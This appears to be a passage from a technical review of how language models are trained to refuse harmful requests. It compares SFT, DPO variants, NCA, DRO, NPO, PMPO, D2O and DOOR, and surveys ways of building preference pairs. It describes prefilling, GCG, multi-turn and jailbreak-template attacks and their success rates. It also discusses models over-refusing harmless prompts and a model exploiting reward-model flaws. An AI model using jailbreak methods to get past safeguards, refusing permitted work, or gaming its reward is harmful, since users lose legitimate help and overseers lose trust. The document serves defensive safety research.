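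*ORPO* (2024) gives some evidence that this happens in practice. ORPO's loss is the SFT loss plus a term that contrasts the preferred response with a rejected one. When that term had a weight of 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At a weight of 0.5, the rejected responses became less likely. At 1, both became less likely, though the gap between them widened.

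SFT also may not teach the model to refuse once it has started to comply. It trains each token given the tokens before it, so a refusal that begins "I can't" doesn't directly teach the model what to write after "Sure, here is". Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 5% of the time and, when it does, gives a harmful answer 95% of the time. Training might cut the rate of "Sure" openings to 0.5% but barely change how often a harmful answer follows them. An attacker who can write the opening words of the reply would still usually succeed. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes a 2024 variant of SFT that puts a short affirmative opening before the refusal. This teaches the model to refuse even after a bad start, and still requires no harmful answer.

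### What the wording of a refusal teaches

Because a fixed template doesn't depend on the request, a model can easily lower its loss by becoming more likely to refuse anything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which proposes a way to confine refusal training to a small part of the network, tested refusal-only SFT as a comparison. Models trained on about 700 refusals from one category of harm, with no helpful answers, refused requests far outside that category. The paper calls them unusable, "despite passing harmful-only safety acceptance tests". Although the paper promotes a rival method, its result agrees with the rise in false refusals that Neuwinger and colleagues saw even when the training data included helpful answers.

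Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, attribute false refusals to the refusal statement rather than the rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. In their experiments, refusal statements made models rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about where to take a good photo. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. A developer could therefore remove "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" from the refusals and keep the explanation. A rule that detects refusals by keyword would then count many of the new responses as compliance, so the developer would need a better judge.

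### Pointwise DPO

A score promises more than SFT can offer, because it can say how good a response is. To use it, a pointwise loss needs something in place of the prompt-dependent term that DPO cancels. With R for the implicit reward including β, that is the last term in

r(x,y) = R + β log Z(x)

Pointwise DPO, which dates from 2023, makes the smallest change to the original method. It takes σ(r) as the chance that a single response gets a good label, which gives the losses

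Good response: −log σ(R + β log Z(x))

Bad response: −log σ(−R − β log Z(x))

The data are the same as for KTO. If the labels are numbers, a squared error between the score and R + β log Z(x) can replace the logistic loss. The easiest choice is to treat β log Z(x) as a constant, such as 0. With the logistic loss, this gives BCO without its reward shift, which Jung and colleagues found did worse than DPO on Anthropic's preference data.

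Unified language model alignment (ULMA) also uses the pointwise DPO loss, but only on bad responses. It uses the plain SFT loss on good demonstrations and trains on both in a single stage. The rationale is that the model should closely imitate carefully written demonstrations, so it doesn't need to be held near its starting point. On a dataset of refusals alone, ULMA is the same as SFT.

### Noise contrastive alignment

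*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) estimates the prompt-dependent term from several responses to the same prompt. Its method, NCA, is based on the task of guessing whether a response came from the reference model or from the best possible model. A response with a high score is more likely to have come from the best model. Training adjusts the language model until R gives the right odds that a response came from the best model rather than the reference model.

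For K responses with scores r₁ to r_K, the loss is

−Σ [ wᵢ · log σ(Rᵢ) + (1/K) · log σ(−Rᵢ) ]

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(rⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly differences in score affect the weights wᵢ. The first part of the loss raises each response's probability, and the second part lowers it. At the start of training, R is 0, so the sign of wᵢ − 1/K determines whether a response's probability rises or falls. With T at 1, three refusals that score 1 each get a weight of 0.297, and one harmful answer that scores 0 gets 0.109. Subtracting 1/K, which is 0.25 here, gives +0.047 for each refusal and −0.141 for the harmful answer, so training makes the refusals more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

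InfoNCA, a method closely related to NCA, only compares the K responses with one another. With two responses and a temperature close to 0, it is exactly DPO. Chen and colleagues argue that this focus on relative values lets preferred responses lose probability. In their tests, DPO made the preferred responses less likely, while NCA made them more likely.

They trained Mistral models on two datasets. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10. UltraInteract contains preference pairs for reasoning tasks.

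| Measure | SFT | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat score out of 10, 7B model, UltraFeedback | 6.45 | 7.34 | 7.52 |
| Average of eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, 7B model, UltraInteract | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| The same average, 8×7B model | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The gain on reasoning is large, but neither dataset concerns dangerous prompts. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) used NCA for safety training in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*. However, they used its pairwise form, which needs a safe and a less safe response to each prompt.

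NCA accepts absolute scores, but it can't use a score when the prompt has only one response. In that case, K is 1 and the weight w is 1 whatever the score, so NCA treats a perfect refusal and a harmful answer identically.

A low temperature can also turn a near-tie into a strong preference. At Chen and colleagues' default of 0.01, two refusals with scores of 1.00 and 0.98 have weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so a slightly higher score from a judge model for one wording produces almost as strong a push as a real preference pair. A developer who uses NCA on refusals can prevent this by rounding the scores so that equally safe responses tie exactly, or reduce it by raising the temperature. By keeping the likelihood of the preferred response from dropping, NCA might prevent the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues saw with DPO, but there seems to be no published test.

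### Direct reward optimization

NCA needs several responses per prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, wanted to use data such as a user's thumbs-up, where each prompt has one response and one score. Their method, direct reward optimization (DRO), learns the missing term. It minimizes

½ · (r(x,y) − V(x) − R)²

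where V(x) stands for β log Z(x). In the main version, DRO-V, a second network reads the prompt and predicts V(x) while the language model trains. KTO, by contrast, applies one reference point to the whole batch. Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a single best solution, in which V(x) equals β log Z(x) and the language model is the best one for those scores. The proof requires the data to cover every response that the reference model could give.

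They tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback using T5, an older model design, at 770 million and 3 billion parameters. A judge model preferred DRO-V's answers to KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. They tried three settings of β for KTO but only a default setting for DRO-V, which favored KTO. But DRO-V's advantage shrank with the larger model, and even that model is small. Like Chen and colleagues, they used no safety data.

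On ordinary data, DRO-V works better with an accurate baseline, V, for each prompt. In shorter runs on the smaller model, it beat the SFT model 76.6% of the time when it predicted V separately for each prompt, compared with 72.1% when every prompt in a batch shared one value. Training the V network faster than the language model also helped slightly.

### When every response scores 1

Now take an all-refusal prompt and give every sampled response a score of 1. What does each loss do?

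For DRO, suppose first that 1 is the score of every response the model could give. Then Z(x) is the average of exp(1/β), which is just exp(1/β), so

V(x) = β log exp(1/β) = 1

The best model has probabilities π_ref(y|x) · exp(1/β) / exp(1/β), which are the same as the reference model's. The baseline cancels the score, so the model has nothing to learn.

That is the right answer if the model has no harmful responses left. But suppose it gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and that this answer would score 0. With β at 0.1, the best model would give it about once in two million responses. Refusals would rise only from 99% to almost 100%, so nearly all of the useful information is in the harmful answer's score. A dataset of only refusals lacks that score, so every response DRO trains on for this prompt scores 1, and the harmful answer can stay at 1%.

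Refusals alone don't cover every possible response, so the proof of a single best solution no longer applies. The loss on the refusals is 0 whenever V and R add up to 1, so V = 1 with R = 0 fits as well as V = 0.5 with R = 0.5. Where training ends depends on how fast each one moves. If both start at 0 and V moves nine times as fast as R, training ends with V at 0.9 and R at 0.1. The faster V network that helped on UltraFeedback would therefore account for more of the score here. For a stock refusal that starts at a probability of 10%, R can reach at most 0.23 with β at 0.1, so V must be at least 0.77 for the two to add up to 1.

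NCA reaches the same result by another route. When all K scores are equal, every weight wᵢ is 1/K, and the loss for each response becomes

−(1/K) · [log σ(R) + log σ(−R)]

The NCA loss for each sampled refusal is smallest at R = 0, where training starts, so its gradient is zero there. If other training data make a refusal more or less likely, the loss pulls it back toward its original probability. InfoNCA's gradient is also zero at the start, but its loss doesn't hold the refusals near their original probabilities, because R can rise or fall by the same amount for all K responses without changing the loss.

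The outcome for pointwise DPO depends on the baseline. With the baseline fixed at 0, the loss for a refusal labelled good is −log σ(R). The gradient with respect to R has magnitude 1 − σ(R), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 when R reaches 2, so training keeps raising R for refusals, but more and more weakly. If the developer instead trained a network to predict the baseline, the network could reduce the loss by predicting ever larger values for dangerous prompts, absorbing the label as V does in DRO.

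SFT keeps raising the probability of the stored refusals because its loss has no baseline. Averaged over all of the model's own responses, the gradients of the log probabilities cancel exactly, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The gradients from a few stored refusals don't cancel, so repeated training makes their particular wording more likely. On a prompt that the model already refuses 99% of the time, this is most of what SFT can do, since the total probability of refusing can rise by only one percentage point. This is compatible with the derivation by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, in which SFT aims at the reference model's distribution reweighted by each response's chance of being good. If every response is good, that distribution is the reference model itself, but a handful of stored refusals doesn't represent the whole distribution.

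| Loss | What replaces β log Z(x) | Effect on the refusals at the start | Effect once they have become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing | Raises them | Keeps raising them |
| Pointwise DPO | A constant, here 0 | Raises them | Keeps raising them, more weakly |
| NCA | An estimate from the K scores | None | Lowers them again |
| InfoNCA | Nothing, because it cancels | None | None if all rose equally |
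| DRO, V learned for each prompt | V(x) = 1 | None once V has reached 1 | Lowers them again |
| DRO, one V for a mixed batch | The batch average, for example 0.5 | Raises them | Raises them until R is 0.5 |

A label on a single refusal therefore changes the model only to the extent that the score differs from the baseline. The better a baseline predicts the score from the prompt alone, the less the model learns from prompts whose responses always get the same score. Reinforcement learning methods that subtract the average reward of a group of responses have the same problem.

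The last row of the table shows how a cruder baseline, a V shared across the batch, can bring back the push toward refusal. If half of the batch is refusals that score 1 and the other half is ordinary answers that average 0, the shared V is about 0.5 and the refusals score above it. They do so only because dangerous prompts are easy to score well on. The model would learn to refuse more without any evidence that refusing those prompts was better than some alternative. If the batch contained only refusals, the shared V would rise to 1 and the push would disappear again.

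Some later methods avoid estimating the baseline but still have trouble with ties. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each score with its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, scaled from 0 to 1. If no scores tie, the ranks are spread evenly, and Z has the same known value for every prompt, β(exp(1/β) − 1). When every response scores 1, that value is wrong, and the result depends on how the developer ranks ties. With β at 0.1, giving all the tied responses the top rank makes each one ten times as likely under the training target. Giving them all the middle rank makes each about fifteen times less likely, so the model would learn to avoid its own refusals.

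When every response to a prompt is a refusal, the developer may want a loss that teaches the model nothing. Such a loss avoids the extra false refusals that SFT can cause, and NCA might also protect existing refusals while the model trains on other prompts. This follows from the formulas, but nobody seems to have tested it. If the developer wants to strengthen the refusals, SFT is simpler than a scored loss. The training data would preferably combine varied refusals that give reasons with helpful answers to harmless prompts.

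A single contrasting response changes the training signal. If a prompt has nine refusals that score 1 and one harmful answer that scores 0, the best value of V at the start of DRO training is 0.9. Each refusal is then 0.1 above this baseline and the harmful answer is 0.9 below it, so training pushes hardest against the harmful answer, the response the developer most wants to remove.

Absorption is a bigger problem on all-harmful prompts, where every response scores 0. DRO can settle on V = 0 and R = 0, and NCA again gives every response a weight of 1/K, so both can leave the harmful responses as likely as before. SFT can't use these responses at all, but pointwise DPO with a fixed baseline makes them less likely, because a bad label counts against a response regardless of the other responses' scores.

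## Training on harmful responses alone

When every response to a prompt x is harmful, the developer has examples of what the model shouldn't write but none of what it should write instead. The simplest way to use these examples is gradient ascent, which reverses SFT by minimising log π(y⁻|x) for each harmful response y⁻. Every training step then makes that response less likely.

### Why gradient ascent damages models

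SFT has a natural end because a response's probability can't exceed 1, but gradient ascent can keep improving its loss indefinitely by making a response less likely. Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% improves the loss by 2.3, and so does lowering it from one in a million to one in ten million, though no user would notice the second change. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient stays about as strong after a response has become very unlikely, so the model keeps moving away from where it started.

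In tests that trained a Llama 2 model to forget invented authors, gradient ascent soon made the model write gibberish. Even with only 1% of the authors to forget, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. Stopping early would help, but the tests revealed no pattern in when to stop. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* also reports that gradient ascent on harmful answers greatly lowered scores on tests of knowledge and common sense.

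Negative preference optimization (NPO), the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, is DPO with the preferred response left out:

(2/β) · log(1 + (π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))^β)

Apart from the factor 2/β, this is pointwise DPO's loss for a bad response with the baseline fixed at 0. It can't fall below 0, and its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

2 · π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

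The weight is 1 at the start of training. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.24 when the response's log probability has dropped by 20, and to 0.01 when it has dropped by 50. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves away from the starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. As β approaches 0, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

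NPO did much better at forgetting. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with SFT on the remaining authors passed the test for meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Increasing the weight of the SFT term, called a retain loss, also improved forgetting up to a weight of about 2, but higher weights began to hinder it.

But because NPO's loss is bounded, its gradient can fade too soon for safety. When the log probability of a long answer drops by 50, the probability of each token changes only slightly on average. The model is then very unlikely to produce that exact text, and NPO has almost stopped lowering its probability, but a paraphrase of the same instructions may still be likely. Zhang and colleagues left adversarial prompts to future work.

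### Where the probability goes

NPO limits how hard training pushes against a harmful answer, but it doesn't control where the lost probability goes. After NPO with a retain loss, the Llama 2 model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong facts. That is a good result for forgetting, but on a question about explosives, the same behavior could produce fluent but flawed instructions instead of a refusal, and those may still be dangerous.

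*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* derives a squeezing effect for single outputs such as tokens, in which lowering one output's probability shifts most of the lost probability to the most likely alternative. According to *SPS* (2026), the effect also holds for whole responses. When a prompt has only harmful responses, the most likely alternative to one is probably another harmful response, which would gain most of that probability.

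Negative-only training works better where the model already has good alternatives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models on mathematics by penalising wrong solutions without rewarding right ones. Accuracy improved whether the models had one attempt per problem or many. According to the paper, probability moved to other plausible steps that the models already favoured, which helps most when a model already reasons well. A model that always answers a dangerous request does not already favour a good alternative.

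### Subtracting harmful answers from the reference model

Abdolmaleki and colleagues make this dependence on the starting model explicit. Their method, preference-based MPO (PMPO), adapts an older reinforcement learning method called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. The target is the same one from which they derive SFT:

π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x,y) / Z(x)

To use bad responses, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace P(good|x,y) with 1 − P(bad|x,y) and rearrange. The result is an objective for rejected responses, which training maximises:

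−(average of log π(y|x) over rejected responses) − β · KL(π_ref, π)

The first part is gradient ascent. The KL term averages log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x) over responses from the reference model, the opposite direction from the KL penalty in RLHF. Since the reference model is frozen, lowering this KL divergence amounts to SFT on responses sampled from it. The objective is therefore SFT on the reference model's responses minus SFT on the rejected ones. If the two parts are in the right proportion, the rejected responses cancel out and the rest remain.

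Suppose that, on one prompt, the reference model gives harmful answers that a judge has labelled 90% of the time, refusals 6% of the time, and harmful answers that the judge has missed 4% of the time. In the objective, log π then has these total weights:

- labelled harmful answers: 0.90β − 1
- refusals: 0.06β
- unlabelled harmful answers: 0.04β

When no weight is negative, the best model gives each kind of answer a probability proportional to its weight. At β = 1/0.90, or about 1.11, the labelled harmful answers have a weight of 0, so the model never produces them and keeps refusals and unlabelled harmful answers in their original ratio of 6 to 4.

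| β | Labelled harmful answers | Refusals | Unlabelled harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Below 1.11 | No stable solution | | |
| 1.11 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Below 1.11, the first weight is negative, so making the labelled answers less likely always improves the objective, as in gradient ascent. This is why the method needs the KL term. Above 1.11, the KL term preserves some of the harmful answers along with the refusals.

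The right β is 1 divided by the share of responses that the judge rejects, so it differs between prompts. A prompt with 20% rejected responses needs a β of 5. The derivation gives each prompt its own weight, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced it with a single constant for simplicity. They used 2 in most of their rejected-only experiments. This suits their data because they usually rejected half of the responses, but it would barely help on the prompt with 20% rejected.

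Even with the ideal β, the model in the example still gives a harmful answer 40% of the time. If the reference model had refused 4% of the time and given unlabelled harmful answers 6% of the time, the trained model would refuse only 40% of the time. If the reference model had never refused, removing the labelled answers would leave only harmful ones. The developer can repeat the process by sampling from the new model, labelling the harmful answers that the judge missed, and removing those too. This helps only if the model already has some probability of refusing.

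The calculation assumes that training can remove the labelled answers without affecting the others. But training against one set of harmful instructions may also make similar ones less likely, which would leave less than 40% harm. Squeezing could also raise or lower the figure.

Estimating the KL term is harder when good answers are rare. If a model refuses 6% of the time, there is a 61% chance that eight samples contain no refusal. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore compare the full set of next-token probabilities at each position of a sampled response. The probability of a first token such as "Sorry" then counts even if no sample begins with it. They list the need for a good KL estimate as a limitation of the method.

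### What the PMPO experiments tested

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared training on accepted responses alone, rejected responses alone, and both together. They began with standard mathematical functions and simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. At each step the model proposed four actions, and they labelled the best two accepted and the worst two rejected. The model learned most of these tasks from rejected actions alone, but only with β above 1. Without the KL term, training could quickly collapse. Training on accepted actions hardly depended on β.

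Another experiment had only one labelled action for each situation, which is closer to having a single harmful response to a prompt. The researchers trained a robot arm to stack objects using 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor, and labelled actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. Imitating all the recordings gave an average reward of 24, and imitating only the accepted actions gave 27. Imitating all the recordings while pushing away from the rejected actions gave 77, and adding the accepted actions raised this to 93. Imitation serves the same purpose here as the KL term. The rejected actions helped far more than the accepted ones, though the researchers say they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

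The language experiment trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the bottom two counted as rejected. Training on rejected answers alone raised the reward when β was high enough, but training on both preferred and rejected answers raised it faster. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's, although this preference weakened later in training as the model exploited flaws in the reward model.

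The prompts in the PMPO experiments were mostly ordinary requests, and "rejected" meant only that an answer ranked in the lower half. The remaining answers were usually acceptable, so making rejected answers less likely tended to make acceptable ones more likely. The experiments show that PMPO can learn from rejected answers alone, but not that it can teach a model to refuse a prompt when all the training responses to it are harmful.

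### The case for negative labels

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that safety training should rely mainly on negative labels. Which answer is better depends on the user and the situation, so no set of comparisons can capture it fully. Prohibitions, such as a rule against giving instructions for violence, are separate and can be checked one at a time. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of permitted answers, and with enough of them, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable. Cheng exempts qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which may still need positive examples.

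The argument works better for rules than for training examples. A rule against bomb instructions covers every wording, while a labelled response is one text from which the model has to generalise. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It trained part of a model to produce wrong answers to test questions, and this training included no correct answers. On new questions, wrong answers still became more likely and correct ones less likely, so this part of the model had evidently learned something general about being wrong. But it learned by imitating wrong answers, and training a model by making them less likely may not teach the same thing.

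Cheng presents no new experiments and cites NPO and the mathematics result above as support. Cheng also cites distributional dispreference optimization (D2O) as a method that learns only from dispreferred responses. D2O needs only negative labels from humans, but its training also uses responses written by the model, and these matter a great deal.

### Using the model's own answers as anchors

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, developed D2O because they found that many human-preferred responses in safety datasets were themselves harmful. They discard those responses and keep the human-labelled harmful ones. For each prompt, they sample K responses from the model and use their average in place of DPO's preferred response:

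−log σ( (β/K) · Σ log(π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x)) − α · log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

Here y₁ to y_K are the model's own responses, and α sets how strongly training pushes against the harmful response. Training keeps the model's own responses likely while making the harmful response less likely. If one of the model's own responses is harmful, the others dilute its influence. Duan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts during sampling, including instructions to behave morally, to get safer and more varied responses.

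They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with K = 11. Separate reward models scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and helpfulness, where higher is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, considering both qualities, preferred the trained model to the original Alpaca.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
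|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO, one human-labelled pair per prompt | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, self-generated responses preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O without self-generated responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O without the added instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

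D2O reduced harmfulness the most. It beat DPO trained on the full dataset, which scored −3.16 for harmfulness with 23 times as many human labels. Two human raters who compared answers to 200 prompts also found D2O's the least harmful. However, D2O lowered helpfulness from −11.86 to −13.17. DPO on the same self-generated data kept nearly all of the original helpfulness but reduced harmfulness less. Neither method lowered general knowledge, as measured by MMLU.

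Without self-generated responses, D2O's loss has the same form as NPO's, so this row shows how NPO performs on safety data. Training with this loss reduced harmfulness almost as much as DPO with human-labelled pairs, which suggests that the human-preferred responses contributed little. Gradient ascent reduced harmfulness much less. Duan and colleagues describe its result as catastrophic unlearning, but the trained model's MMLU score was the same as Alpaca's, so this run may have changed the model very little.

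The last row is the most relevant to all-harmful prompts. When Duan and colleagues sampled without the added instructions, D2O left harmfulness at 1.09, worse than with no self-generated responses. This is probably because many of the anchors were harmful, so training encouraged the kind of answer it was meant to suppress. On a prompt that draws only harmful answers, every anchor would be harmful unless an instruction changed the model's behaviour. Like PMPO, D2O therefore depends on good behaviour from the model, but with D2O the developer can first use instructions to bring it out.

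More anchors also helped preserve helpfulness. With one anchor, D2O still reduced harmfulness more than DPO with human-labelled pairs, but it made the model considerably less helpful. Nine anchors gave the best results. Anchor quality also mattered. On Phi-3-mini, a newer small model, using anchors checked by GPT-4o raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78 and barely changed harmfulness. The drawback is the computation required, since the Alpaca run needed 168,000 responses.

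The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason to use the model's own wording for refusals. It describes a trial of DPO with human-written refusals as the preferred responses. The model assigned these texts very low probability, and training on them raised the refusal rate and made the model lose other skills. Refusals that the model wrote under a special instruction didn't have these side effects. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

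### Adding refusals that start late

None of these negative losses tells the model what to write once it has begun a harmful answer. Dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), the method proposed in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combines NPO with SFT on refusals that follow an unsafe beginning:

−log π(refusal | prompt, first k tokens of y⁻) + NPO loss on y⁻

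For each example, the developer cuts the harmful answer off at a random point and trains the model to refuse from there. If the answer to a question about breaking into a car is cut off after "Step 1: Find a thin", the model trains on a refusal that comes straight after those words. Unlike in DPO, the push towards the refusal doesn't weaken as the harmful answer becomes less likely. A retain loss on ordinary questions and answers protects the model's other abilities.

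A weighted form, W-DOOR, puts more emphasis on the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is

(π*(token)/π_ref(token))^(1/τ)

where π* is a model already trained for safety, for example with DPO, and τ is 5 in the main experiments. If π* makes "cannot" 32 times as likely as the reference model does, that token gets a weight of 2. A token that both models find equally likely gets a weight of 1.

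DOOR's training data included both a refusal and a harmful answer for each of its 400 dangerous prompts, so DOOR isn't a negative-only method. The data also included 400 ordinary prompts. The original model wrote the refusals. The researchers trained a copy of it on 110 harmful examples, sampled the harmful answers from that copy, and checked both kinds of response by hand.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. GCG is an automated search for text that, when added to a prompt, makes a model comply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker works towards the harmful request over several messages.

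| Training | Prefilling attack success | GCG attack success | Multi-turn attack success | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT after unsafe beginnings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Most of the gain against prefilling came from SFT after unsafe beginnings, which uses harmful text only as context. Adding NPO helped more against GCG, cutting attack success from 14.3% to 9.3%. Against multi-turn attacks, DOOR's improvement over the original model was three of 94 conversations. The researchers suggest this is because the training data contained no long conversations. They prepared all the GCG and multi-turn attacks against the original model, so attacks adapted to the trained model may succeed more often.

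DOOR and W-DOOR reduced general ability slightly. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.5% with DOOR and 57.3% with W-DOOR. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell more, from 53.6% to 50.4% with DOOR and 50.7% with W-DOOR.

XSTest is a collection of prompts for measuring false refusals, such as harmless questions that contain words like "kill". The refusal rates in the table look too high to be false refusals alone. The paper reports using 350 safe prompts from XSTest, but the collection has only 250 safe prompts, so the rates may include correct refusals of unsafe ones. The rise from 40.9% to 44.0% with W-DOOR is still a warning sign. The researchers think some of the random beginnings were too short to be harmful, so the model may have learned to switch to a refusal after innocent words. Longer training often reduced these refusals without making the model less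 safe.

W-DOOR did less well in an outside test. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B with W-DOOR as a baseline for their own method, using the original settings. They attacked it with harmful requests that SORRY-Bench had reworded in ten ways, such as role play and appeals to authority. Average attack success fell only from 41.6% to 35.4%, while the refusal rate on 100 harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 9%. In the original paper, W-DOOR had cut the success of prefilling attacks on Gemma-2-2B from 34.6% to 0.5%. Learning to recover from an unsafe beginning evidently helped much less against persuasive requests, which the model has to refuse from the first word.

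## Generating the missing response

D2O and DOOR both relied on text that their developers had to create. A developer who can produce the missing response can use ordinary preference pairs. When all the existing responses to a prompt are harmful, the missing one is a refusal, which is easy to write and safe to store. A prompt with only refusals needs a harmful answer, which can be hard to get and dangerous to store.

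### Four ways to make a contrast

Adversarial prompting gets the harmful answer from the same model by changing the prompt. The developer rewords the request, or surrounds it with text that weakens the effect of safety training, until the model complies. The harmful answer is in the model's own words, but it answers a different prompt, so the developer has to choose which prompt to pair it with. If the developer uses the adversarial prompt, the answer is one the model actually gives to it, and only a refusal is missing. The model already refuses the plain prompt, so using that one completes the pair, but with a harmful answer the model would almost never give to that prompt. The answer may also contain traces of the adversarial wording, such as the voice of a fictional character, and the model could learn to avoid the character instead of the harm.

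Another option, which Neuwinger and colleagues declined, is to send the plain prompt to a less guarded model, such as an early version from before safety training or an open model with weak safeguards. This makes a harmful answer easy to get, but the answer comes from a different model, with its own style and gaps in knowledge.

*RLCD* (2023) proposes generating the two responses from opposing versions of each prompt, one that encourages the desired quality, such as harmlessness, and one that discourages it. Developers usually sample both responses in the same way, so the two often resemble each other. In RLCD, the same model answers both versions, and the answer to the encouraging version automatically counts as preferred. The pairs then train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

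The method starts from a model without safety training, which will follow either instruction. A well-trained model may refuse both. If it refuses the discouraging version 80% of the time, 80% of the pairs will contain two refusals. Razin and colleagues made two models comply more with a dataset that had a smaller share of such pairs. On all-refusal prompts, a developer would therefore have to check every supposedly harmful answer before using it.

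The last option is to revise an existing answer. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic used the rewritten answers for SFT, but the original and the revision also make a natural preference pair. In a later method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), a stronger model improves an answer with as few changes as possible, so that the two versions differ in little else.

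Revision suits all-harmful prompts, where the developer can remove the dangerous part of an answer and keep the rest. It is much less useful for all-refusal prompts, because a stock refusal contains nothing to build on, and turning a safe partial answer into a harmful one means writing the dangerous content that the developer wanted to avoid.

### How NVIDIA built pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano

*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA combined several of these methods to make safety pairs for an open model. For harmful prompts, the pipeline has five steps:

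1. Collect prompts from four existing datasets, two of which cover dangerous content and two of which cover common jailbreak techniques.
2. Generate safe responses by adding instructions that encourage a suitable refusal. For prompts about self-harm, these instructions encourage the model to mention suicide prevention helplines.
3. Generate unsafe responses, either with jailbreak templates or by sending the prompt directly and using a safety classifier to find harmful outputs.
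4. Do this with five open models, and filter the results so that only safe responses can become preferred and only unsafe ones can become rejected.
5. Pick one response at random from each list, which gives one pair per prompt.

If all five models refuse a prompt even with a jailbreak template, the unsafe list stays empty and there is no pair. The pipeline therefore reduces the number of prompts that have only refusals but can't eliminate them.

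NVIDIA did not train Nemotron directly on these pairs. It used them, along with general preference data, to train a much larger model as a judge. The judge reads two responses, reasons about them, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward in training is

−10 · (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − (error in first score) − (error in second score) − (error in ranking)

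Suppose the correct scores are 4 and 1 and the correct ranking is 1. A judge that gives scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2 has errors of 0, 1 and 1, so its reward is −2. NVIDIA also showed the judge each pair in both orders to keep it from favouring a position.

Nemotron then wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compared each one with the next in a circle. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Nemotron learns from its own responses, so the harmful answers from the five open models affect it only through the judge's scores. This avoids lowering the probability of text that Nemotron would never write, but it doesn't stop the judge from learning the wrong distinction.

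Random selection helps keep the judge from relying on a model's style only if each of the five models appears about equally often among the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose one poorly guarded model writes half of the rejected responses but only a tenth of the preferred ones. Five in six of its responses are then rejected, and the judge can do well by recognising its style. A developer can prevent this by balancing the models on each side before picking pairs. The appendix that describes the safety pairs reports no test of how much they helped or whether mixing five models was better than using one.

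### Refusals written by people and by the model

When every response to a prompt is harmful, the developer has to decide whether a person or the model writes the refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a trial in which human-written refusals made the model refuse more and lose other skills, while refusals the model wrote itself did not.

Bilibili, the Chinese video platform that ran the trial, blames the unfamiliar wording of the human-written refusals. Making such text likely requires larger changes to the model, which can affect its other behaviour.

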